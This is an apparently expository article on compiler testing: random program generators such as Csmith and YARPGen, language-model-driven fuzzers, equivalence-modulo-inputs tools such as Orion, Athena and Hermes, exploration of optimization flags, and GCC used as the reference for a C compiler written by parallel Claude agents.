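| Pass | `p1` at the start | `p2` at the start | `p3` after the first line | Effect of `*p3 = 0` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `i` | `j` | `j` | Sets `j` to 0 |
| 2 | Null | `i` | `i` | Sets `i` to 0 |
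| 3 | Null | Null | Null | Undefined behavior |

Deleting only the last line would repair this loop, but the version of Csmith that Yang describes deletes the failing statement and everything after it, which is three of the four lines. Looking for the smallest deletion could mean repeating the full analysis several times.

### What Csmith found

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers over three years. Of these, 281 were in GCC and LLVM.

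| | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | 79 | 202 |
| Crashes | 50 | 136 |
| Miscompilations | 29 | 66 |
| Bugs known to be in the middle end | 49 | 75 |
| Crashes at `-O0` | 2 | 10 |
| Miscompilations at `-O0` | 2 | 9 |

Csmith's designers targeted the middle end, the part of a compiler that optimizes code independently of the source language and the processor. They estimated that each reported bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines. By 2014, the number of reported bugs in GCC and LLVM alone had passed 450.

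One of the GCC bugs was in a shortcut for comparing the result of a division with a constant. GCC first checks whether certain products of the constants would overflow, because the comparison may then have a fixed answer. One version detected an overflow where there was none and replaced `(x / -1) != 1` with 0 (false), even though the comparison is true when `x` is 0.

To see how the compilers had changed, the team compiled a million random programs with ten versions of LLVM and eleven of GCC, each at five optimization levels. This took 20 machines about a week and a half. LLVM's crash rate fell from 4.6% in version 1.9 to 0.002% in version 2.8, and version 2.8 miscompiled about two programs in a million. GCC became more reliable through its 3.x versions, got worse at 4.0.0 after a major change to its internals, and then improved again. For both compilers, the worst version's crash rate was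 at least a thousand times the best version's.

These figures probably overstate the general improvement, because developers had been fixing bugs found with Csmith and the experiment also used Csmith to measure the result. A failure rate is also an unreliable measure of the number of bugs, because one common bug can make thousands of programs fail.

The team also tested programs of different sizes, spending 24 hours on each size range and counting the distinct crashes. Programs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens (words, numbers and symbols), which averaged 81 kilobytes, caused the most. With larger programs, less time is spent starting the compiler and more features can interact. Programs above that range caused fewer distinct crashes, probably because some algorithms in Csmith and the compilers slow down disproportionately on long programs.

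Csmith also found more distinct compiler crashes than older generators. In a week on identical machines, it exposed 86, compared with 33 for the next best, an earlier generator on which Csmith was based, and 9 for McKeeman's. The comparison did not count miscompilations, which are harder to sort into distinct bugs.

In 2011 Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings, heap memory (memory that a program requests while running), recursion, function pointers or unions, which store different types of value in the same place. Its developers later added unions. About 10% of its programs apparently never finish, so the tester stops them after a time limit. Guaranteeing that every program ends would have required very rigid loops. It would also have hidden bugs that make a compiled program stop when it should run forever, some of which the team found.

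### Why a generator stops finding bugs

A generator that tests the same compiler for long enough reaches saturation, the point at which it finds very few new bugs. Csmith had apparently reached it by 2019, when a million tests of LLVM found no bugs. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) points out that a compiler can still have bugs after a generator reaches saturation. Other methods kept finding many bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had stopped finding them.

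Part of the explanation is that some bugs are far easier to trigger than others. One bug might show up in 1% of a generator's programs and another in 0.0001%. The common ones appear first, and once developers have fixed them, each new bug takes more programs to find. The generator can't find other bugs because it never writes the code that would trigger them.

In *A New Compiler Fuzzing Paper*, Regehr discusses another generator that found many more bugs than Csmith in a 12-hour run. It kept its arithmetic safe through analysis instead of wrappers. Regehr argues that any new C generator is likely to find bugs that Csmith cannot, because writing a program involves "a hundred little choices", such as the size of functions, and nobody knows in advance which of them matter. In the discussion below the post, he agrees that the comparison was not entirely fair, since the compilers had had several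 years to develop an "immunity" to Csmith.

Measurements of code coverage, the share of the compiler's own code that runs during the tests, support the same conclusion. *GapForge* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Csmith's programs covered 51.08% of GCC's core code after 24 hours. After 72 hours, Csmith had written three times as many programs but covered no additional lines. Its coverage of LLVM likewise stayed at 59.16%.

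A generator can still find bugs when it barely raises coverage, because a line of compiler code can work for one program and fail for another. In 2011, adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own test suite raised line coverage only from 75.13% to 75.58%, at a time when Csmith was finding hundreds of bugs.

The compiler's settings can also keep tests from reaching some of its code. A level such as `-O3` runs a fixed sequence of optimizations, so an early one may remove the pattern that a later one acts on, and some optimizations are not in the sequence. Zhou, Limpanukorn and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Testing of Compiler Optimizations via Grammar-Level Composition Styles*, sampled 37 LLVM optimizations. Tests that went through the standard sequence missed 12, while tests aimed at individual optimizations reached all 37.

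### YARPGen's answer

YARPGen, the generator that Livinskii and colleagues built, avoids undefined arithmetic without wrapping every risky operator. It calculates the value of each expression as it generates the program. If an operation would have undefined behavior on its operands' values, YARPGen replaces it with a similar one.

| Operation | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| `-a` | `a` is the most negative value | `+a` |
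| `a + b` | Overflow | `a - b` |
| `a - b` | Overflow | `a + b` |
| `a * b` | Overflow | `a / b`, or `a - b` in one special case |
| `a / b` | `b` is zero | `a * b` |

YARPGen leaves all other operations as ordinary arithmetic, so the compiler can apply optimizations that a wrapper would block. The method works because YARPGen's programs have no loops and start from known values, which lets the generator track the value of every variable and the direction of every branch. If the compiler also had the starting values, it could compute the results in advance and skip most of its optimizations. To prevent this, YARPGen puts the starting values and the test code in separate files, which the compiler translates one at a time.

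YARPGen could therefore print the correct answer along with the program. Livinskii and colleagues still compare compilers, because if they included the expected answer, a tool that shortens a failing program would have to correct it after many of its changes.

To delay saturation, YARPGen uses generation policies, which vary the kind of code it writes from one part of a program to another. For example, LLVM can simplify `(x & c1) ^ (x & c2)` to `x & (c1 ^ c2)`, where `c1` and `c2` are constants. A generator that chooses every operator independently will seldom write this pattern. YARPGen therefore uses only bitwise operators in some regions of the program, and only, say, addition, subtraction and negation in others. It also reuses earlier constants and subexpressions. Before generating each program, it randomly resets 23 of its probability settings, so 85% of the variables may have type `char`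 in one program and 3% in the next.

Over two years YARPGen found 83 new bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's C++ compiler. Miscompilations accounted for 51 of the GCC bugs and 46 of the Intel bugs, but only 9 of the LLVM bugs. Developers of applications such as Chromium and LibreOffice independently ran into about 10% of the LLVM bugs.

The evidence for the policies is weaker. The team selected nine LLVM crashes that YARPGen could trigger again within 72 hours, then ran it for 72 hours with the policies and 72 hours without them. Four of the crashes appeared only with the policies, and none appeared only without them, but two of those four appeared just once, possibly by luck. Of the other five, three appeared more often with the policies and two more often without them. The team suggests switching the policies off for some runs.

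YARPGen does not replace Csmith, because it leaves large parts of a compiler untested. It does not generate function calls within its test code, and only an experimental version generates loops, which are simple.

### Generators of 2026

*MLIR-Smith* (Ates, Dobrosavljević et al., 2026) adapts Csmith's design to MLIR, a framework for building compilers. MLIR programs consist of operations, and anyone can define new ones, so a generator cannot have all their rules built in. Instead, whoever defines an operation supplies a function that generates valid examples of it. Like Csmith, MLIR-Smith builds programs from the top down, undoes failed attempts and does not guarantee that a program ends. By comparing outputs, Ates and colleagues found multiple bugs across four compiler systems.

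Other recent generators use language models to write the test programs. *FeatureFuzz* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to extract 74,362 features from the reports and fixes for 18,158 GCC bugs, each feature consisting of an English description and a code fragment. A second model takes two features at random and adds others that could connect them, and a third writes a program that contains them all. One crash in GCC 15 required four features together, including an array index beyond the end of the array and a jump to the address of a function.

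In 24-hour tests on GCC and LLVM, FeatureFuzz found 167 distinct crashes, the next best tool found 60, and YARPGen found none. The tests excluded Csmith because it was already saturated. In a further three-day run on newer compiler versions, FeatureFuzz found 122 bugs, and developers have confirmed 106 of them.

FeatureFuzz looks only for crashes, so its programs do not need to have only one correct output. Only about 40% of them compile. The program with the out-of-bounds index has undefined behavior, so a difference in its output would not be evidence of a bug, but the crash was still worth reporting.

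GapForge also looks for miscompilations. It picks a source file of the compiler that existing tests cover poorly. One language model then identifies the kind of program and the compiler options that would reach the untested lines, and another writes the program. In 72 hours, GapForge covered 68.13% of GCC's core code and 69.11% of LLVM's. It reached 3,452 lines of GCC that the official test suite does not reach, while Csmith reached no such lines.

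GapForge found 12 failures, five in GCC and seven in LLVM. Eight were crashes and four were miscompilations, which it detected by comparing outputs across optimization levels `-O0` to `-O3`. GapForge prompts the model to write deterministic programs that comply with C99. This instruction is a weaker safeguard than Csmith's analysis, and Zhu and colleagues treat a mismatch only as a potential bug.

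The ranking of these tools depends on what the testers count. LegoFuzz assembles programs from a library of functions that a language model helped prepare. It found no crashes in the FeatureFuzz experiments. In the GapForge experiments, which also counted miscompilations and used different compiler versions, LegoFuzz found more failures than GapForge but covered less of the compilers' code.

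## How can a compiler be tested against itself by altering the program?

Comparing compilers requires at least two, and some languages have only one. With a single compiler, a tester can instead alter the program in a way that must leave its output unchanged, compile both versions and compare their outputs. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs give outputs that are related in the expected way, even when nobody knows what any one output should be. It is difficult to find alterations that certainly preserve the output but still change how the compiler optimizes the code.

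### Equivalence on chosen inputs

In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014), Le, Afshari and Su made this easier by asking for less than full equivalence. Two programs P and Q are equivalent modulo an input set I if

P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I.

On inputs outside I, the two may behave differently. Any program that meets this condition for a given P is an EMI variant of P. Here is a small case:

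```c
int P(int x) { if (x < 0) return 0; return x + 1; }
int Q(int x) { return x + 1; }
```

If the input set I contains only 3 and 5, Q is an EMI variant of P because both functions return 4 for 3 and 6 for 5. P returns 0 for −2 and Q returns −1, but this difference doesn't matter because −2 is not in I.

Full equivalence means agreement on every possible input, and no algorithm can decide that for arbitrary programs. Agreement on a few chosen inputs is much easier to guarantee. The tester runs P on each of them and records which statements execute. A statement that never ran cannot have affected those outputs, so the tester can change or delete it. To check the compiler, the tester only has to run both executables on the inputs in I and compare their outputs.

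The compiler is not given I, so it has to produce an executable that works for every input on which the program's behavior is defined. Its analysis of how control and data can flow through the program includes code that never runs in the test, and that analysis determines which optimizations apply. The compiler may therefore optimize P and Q very differently, but the two executables must produce the same output on I. If they don't, the compiler has miscompiled at least one of the programs.

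Most of the test programs in this line of work take no input, so each can run in only one way, and P and its variants are fully equivalent. But a compiler usually cannot work out in advance everything a large program will do, so it still has to correctly translate the parts that never run.

### Orion

Le and colleagues built a tool called Orion, which makes variants only by deleting code. For each test program it does the following.

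1. Compile the program at `-O0` with gcov, a GCC tool that counts how often each line runs.
2. Run the executable on the inputs in I. Save the output and the list of lines that did not run.
3. Go through the program statement by statement. On reaching one that did not run, decide at random whether to delete it together with everything nested inside it. If it stays, make the same choice for each statement nested in it.
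4. Compile the resulting variant at `-O0`, `-O1`, `-Os`, `-O2` and `-O3`, for both 32-bit and 64-bit processors.
5. Run every executable on the inputs in I and compare its output with the saved one.

A different output points to a miscompilation, and a crash in step 4 is also a bug. Orion randomly varies the probability of deletion, so some variants lose a few statements and others lose most of their unused code. Le and colleagues found that about eight variants per program gave a good balance between speed and bugs found.

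Step 3 needs care because gcov records execution by line, not by statement. In the algebra program Mathomatic, gcov marked the first line of a loop as never executed even though a statement inside the loop had run seven times. It did so only because the program always left the loop before reaching the update expression on that line. Deleting the loop would have changed the output, so Orion deletes a statement only if nothing nested inside it ran.

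Deleting unexecuted code adds no undefined behavior on the chosen inputs I, because undefined behavior arises only when a program executes an offending operation. On those inputs, the variant performs the same operations as the original in the same order, so its run is valid if the original's is. An EMI variant may well have undefined behavior on inputs outside I, but the tester never runs it on them.

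Orion therefore does not need most of the analysis that keeps Csmith's programs valid. It has about 1,500 lines of code, compared with Csmith's 40,000.

### A function that became small enough to inline

One of Orion's starting programs came from GCC's test suite. It fills three structs, each with three one-byte fields, and passes them to a function `f` along with another number. The function checks each of the ten values and calls `abort`, which ends the program abnormally, if one is wrong. All the values are right, so none of the ten `abort` calls runs, and every compiler that Le and colleagues tried handled the program correctly.

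In one variant, Orion deleted five of the ten calls. Clang miscompiled that variant for 32-bit Intel-style processors at `-Os` and above. A shortened version looks roughly like this:

```c
struct triple { char first, second, third; };

void check(struct triple t) {
    if (t.first != 1) abort();
    if (t.third != 1) abort();
}

int main(void) {
    struct triple t;
    t.first = 1;  t.second = 1;  t.third = 1;
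    check(t);
}
```

The original `f` was too large for Clang to inline, meaning to copy its body into the place that calls it. Removing half the calls inside it made it small enough. According to LLVM's developers, an optimization called global value numbering then turned the code that set up the struct into a single 32-bit load. The struct is only 24 bits long, so the load read one byte past the struct's end. A later optimization, which splits structs into separate variables, treated the load as undefined behavior and left out instructions that should have filled in the fields.

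The source program was valid throughout. One part of the compiler had introduced the invalid access, and another part took advantage of it. The developer who fixed the bug called the root cause "very, very concerning". The deletions mattered only because they made the function shorter, and adding the keyword `inline` to `f` in the original program exposes the same bug.

Orion exposed a GCC bug in a similar way. A 2,985-line Csmith program contained an inner loop that never ran, and Orion deleted the statements in it that changed a variable `b`. The expression `2147483647 - b` then had the same value on every pass through that loop, so GCC moved it out to an enclosing loop that did run. In the enclosing loop, `b` reaches −1 and the subtraction overflows. GCC had introduced this overflow itself but treated it as undefined behavior in the program, and the executable ran forever instead of stopping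 at once.

### What Orion found

Le and colleagues filed 195 bug reports about GCC and LLVM in eleven months. Developers confirmed 147 of them as distinct bugs and marked 35 as duplicates. The other 13 were still unconfirmed in March 2014. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 were wrong-code bugs, 33 were crashes, and 19 made the compiler hang or run extremely slowly. Most were in the optimizers, as one would expect from the method, with 132 of the 147 appearing at `-O3` and only 36 at `-O1`.

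Wrong-code bugs thus made up about 65% of the total, compared with about 34% of the bugs that Yang and colleagues had reported in the same two compilers. Part of that gap may exist because developers had already fixed many of the crashes that Csmith could trigger. Some of the bugs also affected ordinary software. For example, Orion exposed a GCC miscompilation that other people later ran into when compiling the video player MPlayer.

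The number of bugs found depended heavily on the starting programs, or seeds. Le and colleagues tried about 2,000 small tests, mostly from the compilers' own test suites, but these have little unexecuted code to delete and soon stopped yielding bugs, accounting for only three of the 195 reports. Variants of open-source projects, whose own tests can serve as the input set, produced many mismatches, but the researchers could shrink only one of these failures enough to report it. It was a crash on a variant of the compression program gzip. The other 191 reports came from variants of Csmith programs, which averaged 4,590 lines, of which 1,327 did not run. None of the seeds had triggered a bug before Orion altered them.

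### Athena: inserting code that never runs

Orion only deletes code, so it can run out of variants. Le, Sun and Su (2015) report in *Finding Deep Compiler Bugs via Guided Stochastic Program Mutation* that this can happen with almost every program in one of GCC's test suites. Their tool, Athena, also inserts statements into the unexecuted regions.

Athena takes these statements from elsewhere in the seed program. For each one it records what the statement requires around it, such as an integer variable or an enclosing loop, and it renames variables to fit the new location. One GCC bug involved a loop containing this line:

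```c
h = f == 0 ? 0 : 1 % f;
```

Because `f` is 0, the program sets `h` to 0 and never computes the remainder `1 % f`, which would divide by zero. In a branch that never runs, Athena replaced the statement `c = 1;` with `if (h) break;`. The more complicated control flow caused one of GCC's optimizations to miss the check for whether `1 % f` can fail. GCC then moved the calculation outside the loop, so it always ran and the executable crashed.

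Some bugs appear only after a sequence of changes. Athena applies each change to the current variant and steers the sequence toward programs unlike the seed, using a random sampling method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It scores a variant Q by its distance from the seed P:

Δ(Q) = 0.5 · d(V_Q, V_P) + 0.5 · d(E_Q, E_P) − γ · (difference in size)

V is the set of a program's blocks of straight-line code, and E is the set of possible jumps between them. d(A, B) is 1 minus the fraction of elements in A or B that are in both, so it is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The last term discourages very small variants, which expose fewer bugs, and very large ones, which take long to compile.

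Athena tests every new variant Q*, but it continues from Q* only with probability

min(1, exp(σ · (Δ(Q*) − Δ(Q)))),

where σ is a constant. If Q* is farther from the seed than Q, this probability is 1. If Q* is closer, Athena sometimes continues from it anyway, and is less likely to do so the more distance it would lose.

To test whether Athena's added complexity was necessary, Le and colleagues took 15 bugs that Athena had found and ran both tools from the same seeds for a week. Orion found two of the bugs. Athena found only 11 of them again, despite generating about 28,000 variants per seed. The sample favors Athena because Athena had originally found all 15 bugs, but the results show that many bugs were hard to find by deleting code alone.

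### Hermes: changing code that runs

Altering only unexecuted code has two further drawbacks. The compiler may detect that the code can never run and remove it, along with the alterations. And if the compiler mistranslates code that never runs, the output does not change. *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (Sun, Le and Su, 2016) therefore alters code that does run. Its tool, Hermes, records variables' values at randomly chosen points in the program and uses them to write code whose effect it can predict.

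Suppose that `a` is always 0 at some point. Hermes can insert a block that begins `if (a < 0)`, which never runs, or put an existing statement inside `if (a == 0)`, so that it runs as before. It can also insert a block that does run and then undoes its own effects:

```c
int saved = v;
v = /* new expression */;
if (/* condition known to be false */)
    print(v);
v = saved;
```

The print statement stops the compiler from discarding the new value of `v` as unused. The new expression runs, so it must have no undefined behavior. Hermes assembles the expression from small pieces and checks each operator against every combination of values its operands could have. For instance, it would reject a division if the divisor could be 0.

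In one test, `a` was 0, `c` was 65,535 and the array `f` had two elements. Hermes inserted a block that would read `f[c]` if `a` were negative. GCC moved the read ahead of the condition, and the compiled program crashed. CsmithEdge found the same kind of mistake in Microsoft's compiler.

| | Orion | Athena | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the program | Deletes unexecuted code | Deletes and inserts unexecuted code | Inserts code among statements that run |
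| Testing period | 11 months | 19 months | 13 months |
| Confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM | 147 | 72 | 168 |
| Miscompilations | 95 | 28 | 76 |
| Crashes | 33 | 39 | 90 |
| Hangs and very slow compilation | 19 | 5 | 2 |

These totals cannot be used to rank the tools, because each new tool tested compilers after developers had already fixed many of the bugs its predecessor found. Running the tools side by side gives better evidence. Sun and colleagues ran Athena alongside Hermes for a period, and Athena found only a few bugs. They also gave Athena the seed programs behind 28 recent Hermes bugs, and it triggered three of them.

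They worked out which insertions were needed to trigger each of the same 28 bugs. In 15 cases, blocks with a false condition were enough. Code in such blocks never runs, so much of Hermes's advantage seems to come from placing unexecuted code in the middle of live code, where the compiler cannot easily discard it.

The project's page at UC Davis, where the three tools originated, lists 1,602 bugs in GCC and LLVM, including some found by the group's other testing methods. Developers have fixed 1,007 of them. Researchers elsewhere have applied the idea to compilers for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain (*Soliduzz*, 2026), and to software for quantum computers (*QEMI*, 2026).

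### Building programs for a particular optimization

Random alterations trigger a given optimization only by chance. Loop fusion, for example, merges two loops into one, and LLVM attempts it only if the loops are adjacent and run the same number of times. Zhou and colleagues ran GrayC, a tool that generates random C tests, against Clang at `-O3` for four hours, and it left 47.5% of LLVM's optimization passes untested.

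In *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use pairs of programs to test four loop optimizations. Their tool starts with a Csmith program and, if necessary, adds code so that the chosen optimization can apply. It then applies the optimization itself, in the source code, to produce the second program. The compiler translates both programs under the same settings, and the compiled programs should produce the same output.

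| Optimization | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Loop unrolling | A loop that runs n times | The body appears k times in each pass, where k divides n |
| Loop-invariant code motion | A loop containing an expression whose value never changes | The expression comes before the loop |
| Loop unswitching | A loop containing a condition that never changes | The condition comes first, with a copy of the loop in each branch |
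| Loop fusion | Two loops of equal length, the second using results of the first | One loop does the work of both |

Some alterations require a trial run of the program. To unroll a loop, for instance, the tool has to count the loop's iterations first. If the count is prime, the tool unrolls the loop for the largest smaller number of iterations that has suitable factors and leaves the remaining iterations as they were.

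Wu and colleagues found five bugs that developers confirmed, three in GCC and two in LLVM. Their preliminary evaluation did not compare targeted changes with untargeted ones, so it does not show that targeting particular optimizations finds more bugs. One of their two published examples is a missed overflow report rather than a miscompilation. The program multiplies −66,265,337 by 122, which overflows an `int`. The executable reported the overflow when the multiplication was inside a loop, but after the tool moved the multiplication out, GCC at `-O2` dropped the report. One of the researchers, posting as jiajing_zheng (2024), filed the case with GCC as a fault in its sanitizer.

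*IDOL* (2025) takes the opposite approach for Solidity, a smart-contract language. It undoes optimizations in the source code, which gives the compiler more opportunities to perform them. An initial evaluation found three bugs.

### Requirements and blind spots

Like other forms of differential testing, these comparisons require a deterministic program. Orion, Athena and Hermes also avoid floating-point calculations, because legitimate optimizations can change their rounding.

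*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) recounts how EMI inspired GraphicsFuzz, a tool for testing the compilers in graphics drivers. These compilers translate shaders, small programs that compute images on a graphics processor. Shaders have to use floating-point numbers, and shading languages specify numerical precision so loosely that a shader has no single correct image. GraphicsFuzz applies meaning-preserving changes to a shader, then draws the original and the variants on the same device, so differences in rounding between devices don't affect the comparison. It uses a simple measure of image similarity to ignore the small differences that remain and flag large ones.

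GraphicsFuzz found bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver that the team tested. Some were security holes, including one that let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs. However, the test tolerates small differences between images, so it will miss a miscompilation that changes the image only slightly.

The alterations must also be correct. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) points out that EMI depends heavily on this because there is no second compiler to compare with. A mistake in Hermes once produced a variant with undefined behavior, which led Sun and colleagues to report a GCC bug that did not exist. Shrinking a failing variant can also introduce undefined behavior, because the reducer deletes code that runs. Le and colleagues had to screen the shortened programs with compiler warnings,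 sanitizers, Frama-C and other tools.

Even if the alterations are flawless, the method misses any bug that affects the original and the variant in the same way. Orion's expected output is whatever the compiler under test produced for the original program at `-O0`. The Ubuntu version of GCC described earlier compiled a five-line function so that it returned 1 instead of 0. Orion would record the 1 as the expected output and pass every variant that also returned 1. It also could not alter the miscompiled comparison, because that line runs.

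## Which comparison finds which compiler bugs?

The function that one Ubuntu build of GCC compiled wrongly shows how much depends on what the tester compares. Yang and colleagues give it in full:

```c
int foo(void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

C converts both values to `int` before comparing them, so the correct result is 0. The Ubuntu build returned 1, as a compiler would if it misread the eight bits of `y` as the signed number −1. It returned 1 at every optimization level, so the bug can be found by comparing compilers but not by comparing levels.

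### Ninety hours with each method

Chen and colleagues gave each of the three methods 90 hours to find bugs in GCC 4.4.3 and LLVM 2.6, using the same sequence of Csmith programs.

The cross-compiler test compiled each program with GCC and LLVM at five optimization levels, and once with Intel's compiler, ICC, to settle disagreements. The cross-level test compared the results of `-O1`, `-Os`, `-O2` and `-O3` with those of `-O0` in the same compiler. The equivalence modulo inputs (EMI) test used eight Orion-style variants of each program, and compiled the original and its variants at five levels.

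| | Comparing compilers | Comparing levels | EMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilations per program | 11 | 5 | 45 |
| Programs used to test GCC | 27,990 | 62,552 | 4,794 |
| Programs used to test LLVM | 27,990 | 64,385 | 5,040 |
| Bugs found in GCC | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Bugs found in LLVM | 14 | 13 | 4 |
| Total bugs in 90 hours | 26 | 31 | 16 |
| Total bugs when all three used the same programs | 34 | 28 | 16 |

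In the last row, the researchers tested all three methods on the same Csmith programs and EMI variants, and comparing compilers found more bugs than comparing levels. The order reversed because comparing compilers reveals more bugs per program but takes more than twice as many compilations, so in a fixed time the tester gets through fewer than half as many programs. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the number of programs tested affected the results more than the method did.

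The 90-hour totals may also make comparing optimization levels look more effective than it is. When comparing compilers, the team used the same number of programs, 27,990, for GCC and LLVM, which suggests that a single run tested both. The other two methods had 90 hours for each compiler.

On the same programs, comparing optimization levels and comparing compilers each found 18 GCC bugs. Comparing compilers found more bugs overall because it also revealed six LLVM bugs that comparing levels missed. In the 90-hour runs, five LLVM bugs and no GCC bugs were like the Ubuntu bug, in that all the levels produced the same wrong answer.

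EMI found five bugs in 90 hours that the other methods did not. Comparing optimization levels on EMI's variants would have revealed all five, so the altered programs were useful, but comparing them with the original was not essential. A tester could therefore use the variants with one of the other methods, though they do not fully replace new programs. In a test with 18,900 programs of each kind, comparing optimization levels found 15 bugs with new Csmith programs and 10 with variants, but some of the 10 appeared only with variants.

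In the 90-hour runs, the three methods found 41 distinct bugs. Only eight were found by all three methods, and 17 were found by just one. Chen and colleagues recommend using all three, starting with comparing optimization levels because it needs the fewest resources.

### Counting bugs in old compilers

Chen and colleagues checked five GCC bugs by hand to see how far a count of failing programs can mislead. One bug had caused 877 programs to fail, another 17, and the other three one each. They therefore counted bugs by the commits (recorded changes to the compiler's source code) that fixed them. For each failing program, they found a later version of the compiler that handled it correctly, then repeatedly halved the range of commits in between until they reached the one that had ended the failure. They counted programs fixed by the same commit as one bug.

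The choice of measure changed the ranking. Comparing compilers produced more failing programs than comparing levels, 1,223 against 1,008, but fewer bugs.

Correcting commits are still an imperfect measure. A commit may fix two bugs, or it may only hide one, for example by changing an earlier optimization so that the faulty one no longer receives the code that triggers the bug. Eleven of the commits stated which bugs they fixed, and each listed only one, which suggests that commits rarely fix more than one bug.

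Outsiders cannot use this measure on a compiler whose source code is private. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* (2026) describes using the AI coding tools Codex and Claude to search for bugs in ptxas, Nvidia's compiler for graphics processors. The search produced 40 miscompiled programs in three days, but some probably have the same cause.

The measure also requires compilers old enough that developers have since fixed the bugs. GCC 4.4.3 dates from 2010 and LLVM 2.6 from 2009, when failures were easy to find. Yang and colleagues found that LLVM 2.6 miscompiled about 0.25% of random programs. At version 2.8's rate of two in a million, the 64,385 programs that Chen and colleagues used to compare LLVM's optimization levels would produce about 0.1 failures on average. Their bug counts are therefore weak evidence about current compilers.

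The difference in computation should hold for newer compilers, since it follows from the number of compilations. EMI probably wouldn't still rank last, though. Fresh Csmith programs exposed plenty of bugs in the old versions, so there was less need to alter the programs. The methods that Livinskii and colleagues credit with finding many bugs after Csmith stopped finding many new ones were EMI tools.

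### Beyond the standard levels

Chen and colleagues also found that a higher optimization level does not always reveal more bugs. In GCC, `-O3` revealed fewer bugs than `-O2`, and some bugs that appeared at one level disappeared at the next. They suspected that the particular combination of optimizations caused this.

An optimization level is a preset combination of flags, most of which turn a single optimization on or off. *Where Did My Variable Go?* (2022) reports between 81 and 151 GCC flags that a user can switch off, depending on the level. If each can be on or off independently, there are between 2⁸¹ and 2¹⁵¹ combinations. Testing even 2⁸¹ combinations at a billion per second would take about 77 million years.

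In *Practical Testing of a C99 Compiler Using Output Comparison*, Sheridan (2007) found it most useful to test only with full optimization when time was short. With more time, he combined minimal and full optimization with each of the compiler's three settings for debugging information, for a total of six combinations.

Newer tools look for combinations of optimization flags that are more likely to expose a bug. In *Boosting Compiler Testing via Compiler Optimization Exploration* (2022), Chen and Suo tested combinations beyond the standard optimization levels. These revealed every bug that the standard levels did, and 83.54% of all the bugs appeared only under them. Turning on a single flag could expose or hide a bug. Their tool, COTest, uses machine learning to predict how likely a program is to trigger a bug under each of a varied set of combinations, then tests the program under the most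 promising ones.

*CombCT Compiler Testing via Combinatorial Testing* (2026) applies combinatorial testing to sequences of optimizations. This technique tries to cover all small groups of settings without trying every full combination. For example, 100 on-off flags form 4,950 pairs with four possible states each, or 19,800 cases. Each compilation covers 4,950 of these, so a fairly small number of well-chosen compilations can cover them all.

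Flags normally apply to the whole program. *Unveiling Compiler Faults via Attribute-Guided Compilation Space Exploration* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a tool that instead inserts attributes into the source code. An attribute is an instruction to the compiler about a single function or variable, such as to always inline a function.

| Tool | What it varies | Bugs found in GCC and LLVM | Confirmed or fixed |
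|---|---|---|---|
| COTest | Combinations of flags | 17 | 11 |
| ATLAS | Attributes of individual functions and variables | 73 | 58 |
| CombCT | Sequences of optimizations | 14 | 13 |

Bugs that appear only under unusual compiler flags may affect fewer people than bugs that appear at the standard optimization levels. Yang and colleagues used ordinary settings such as `-O2` because they wanted to find serious bugs. But a bug that requires unusual flags to appear with one program may appear with another program at `-O2`.

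Flags also help to locate a bug once a tester has found it. *Where Did My Variable Go?* finds which optimization lost information needed for debugging by recompiling the program with a different flag switched off each time, until the problem disappears. This requires at most 151 compilations, but it fails if the problem disappears only when two optimizations are off together. It can also point to several flags, because switching off inlining, for example, prevents other optimizations from happening.

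### A vote or a trusted reference

A majority vote among three or more compilers can pick the wrong answer, but Yang and colleagues never saw this happen in three years of testing. They also never saw a vote without a clear winner, or even two unrelated compilers producing the same wrong output for a Csmith program. Their explanation is that most bugs are in code that works on a compiler's internal representation of the program, and these representations differ greatly between compilers.

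This record applies only to unrelated compilers. If a tester gave one vote to each of the Ubuntu build's five optimization levels, the wrong answer would beat two correct compilers five votes to two. CompDiff's results also favored dissimilar pairs, although it was used to find faults in programs rather than compilers.

Another option is to trust a single reference. Chen and colleagues used ICC this way whenever GCC and LLVM disagreed. They would have blamed the wrong compiler if ICC was wrong, and they would not have consulted ICC if GCC and LLVM agreed on a wrong answer. They turned off ICC's optimizations to make it more reliable, but this helps only partly because compilers have bugs at `-O0` too. Yang and colleagues tested five commercial compilers and found miscompilations in each within a few hours.

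A single reference makes the most sense when it is much more reliable than the system being tested, because nearly every mismatch then comes from a bug in the tested system. This was the case in early 2026, when a C compiler written by AI agents was tested against GCC.

### A compiler written by AI agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of the AI company Anthropic describes setting 16 copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a compiler. They wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000.

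The 16 agents could work separately on a test suite by each picking a different failing test. They got stuck on the Linux kernel because it is one huge program. They all kept hitting the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's changes.

Carlini used GCC as a reference to find which kernel files Claude's compiler miscompiled. A script compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with Claude's compiler were not the problem. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. This let each agent work on a different bug. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them required delta debugging.

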